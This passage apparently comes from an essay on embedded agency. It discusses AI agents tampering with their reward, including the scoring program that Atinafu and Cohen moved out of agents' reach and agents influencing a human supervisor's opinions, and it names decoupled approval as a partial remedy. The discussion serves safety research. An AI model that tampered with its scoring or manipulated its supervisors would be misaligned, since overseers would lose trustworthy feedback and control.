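Developers can often enforce these conditions. Atinafu and Cohen moved the scoring program out of the agents' reach, which made the dualistic picture of reward true again for that channel. This is ordinary computer security and doesn't draw on the theory of embedded agency, so it supports those who doubt that the theory has much practical use. Decoupled approval is a modest example of the theory being useful, since its inventors began by asking what happens when feedback is part of the agent's world. It also covers cases that security cannot, because developers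 can't put a human supervisor's opinions out of an agent's reach. Enforcing a separation gets harder as agents become more capable, and an agent whose job is to improve its own code needs access to much of what a developer would want to protect.
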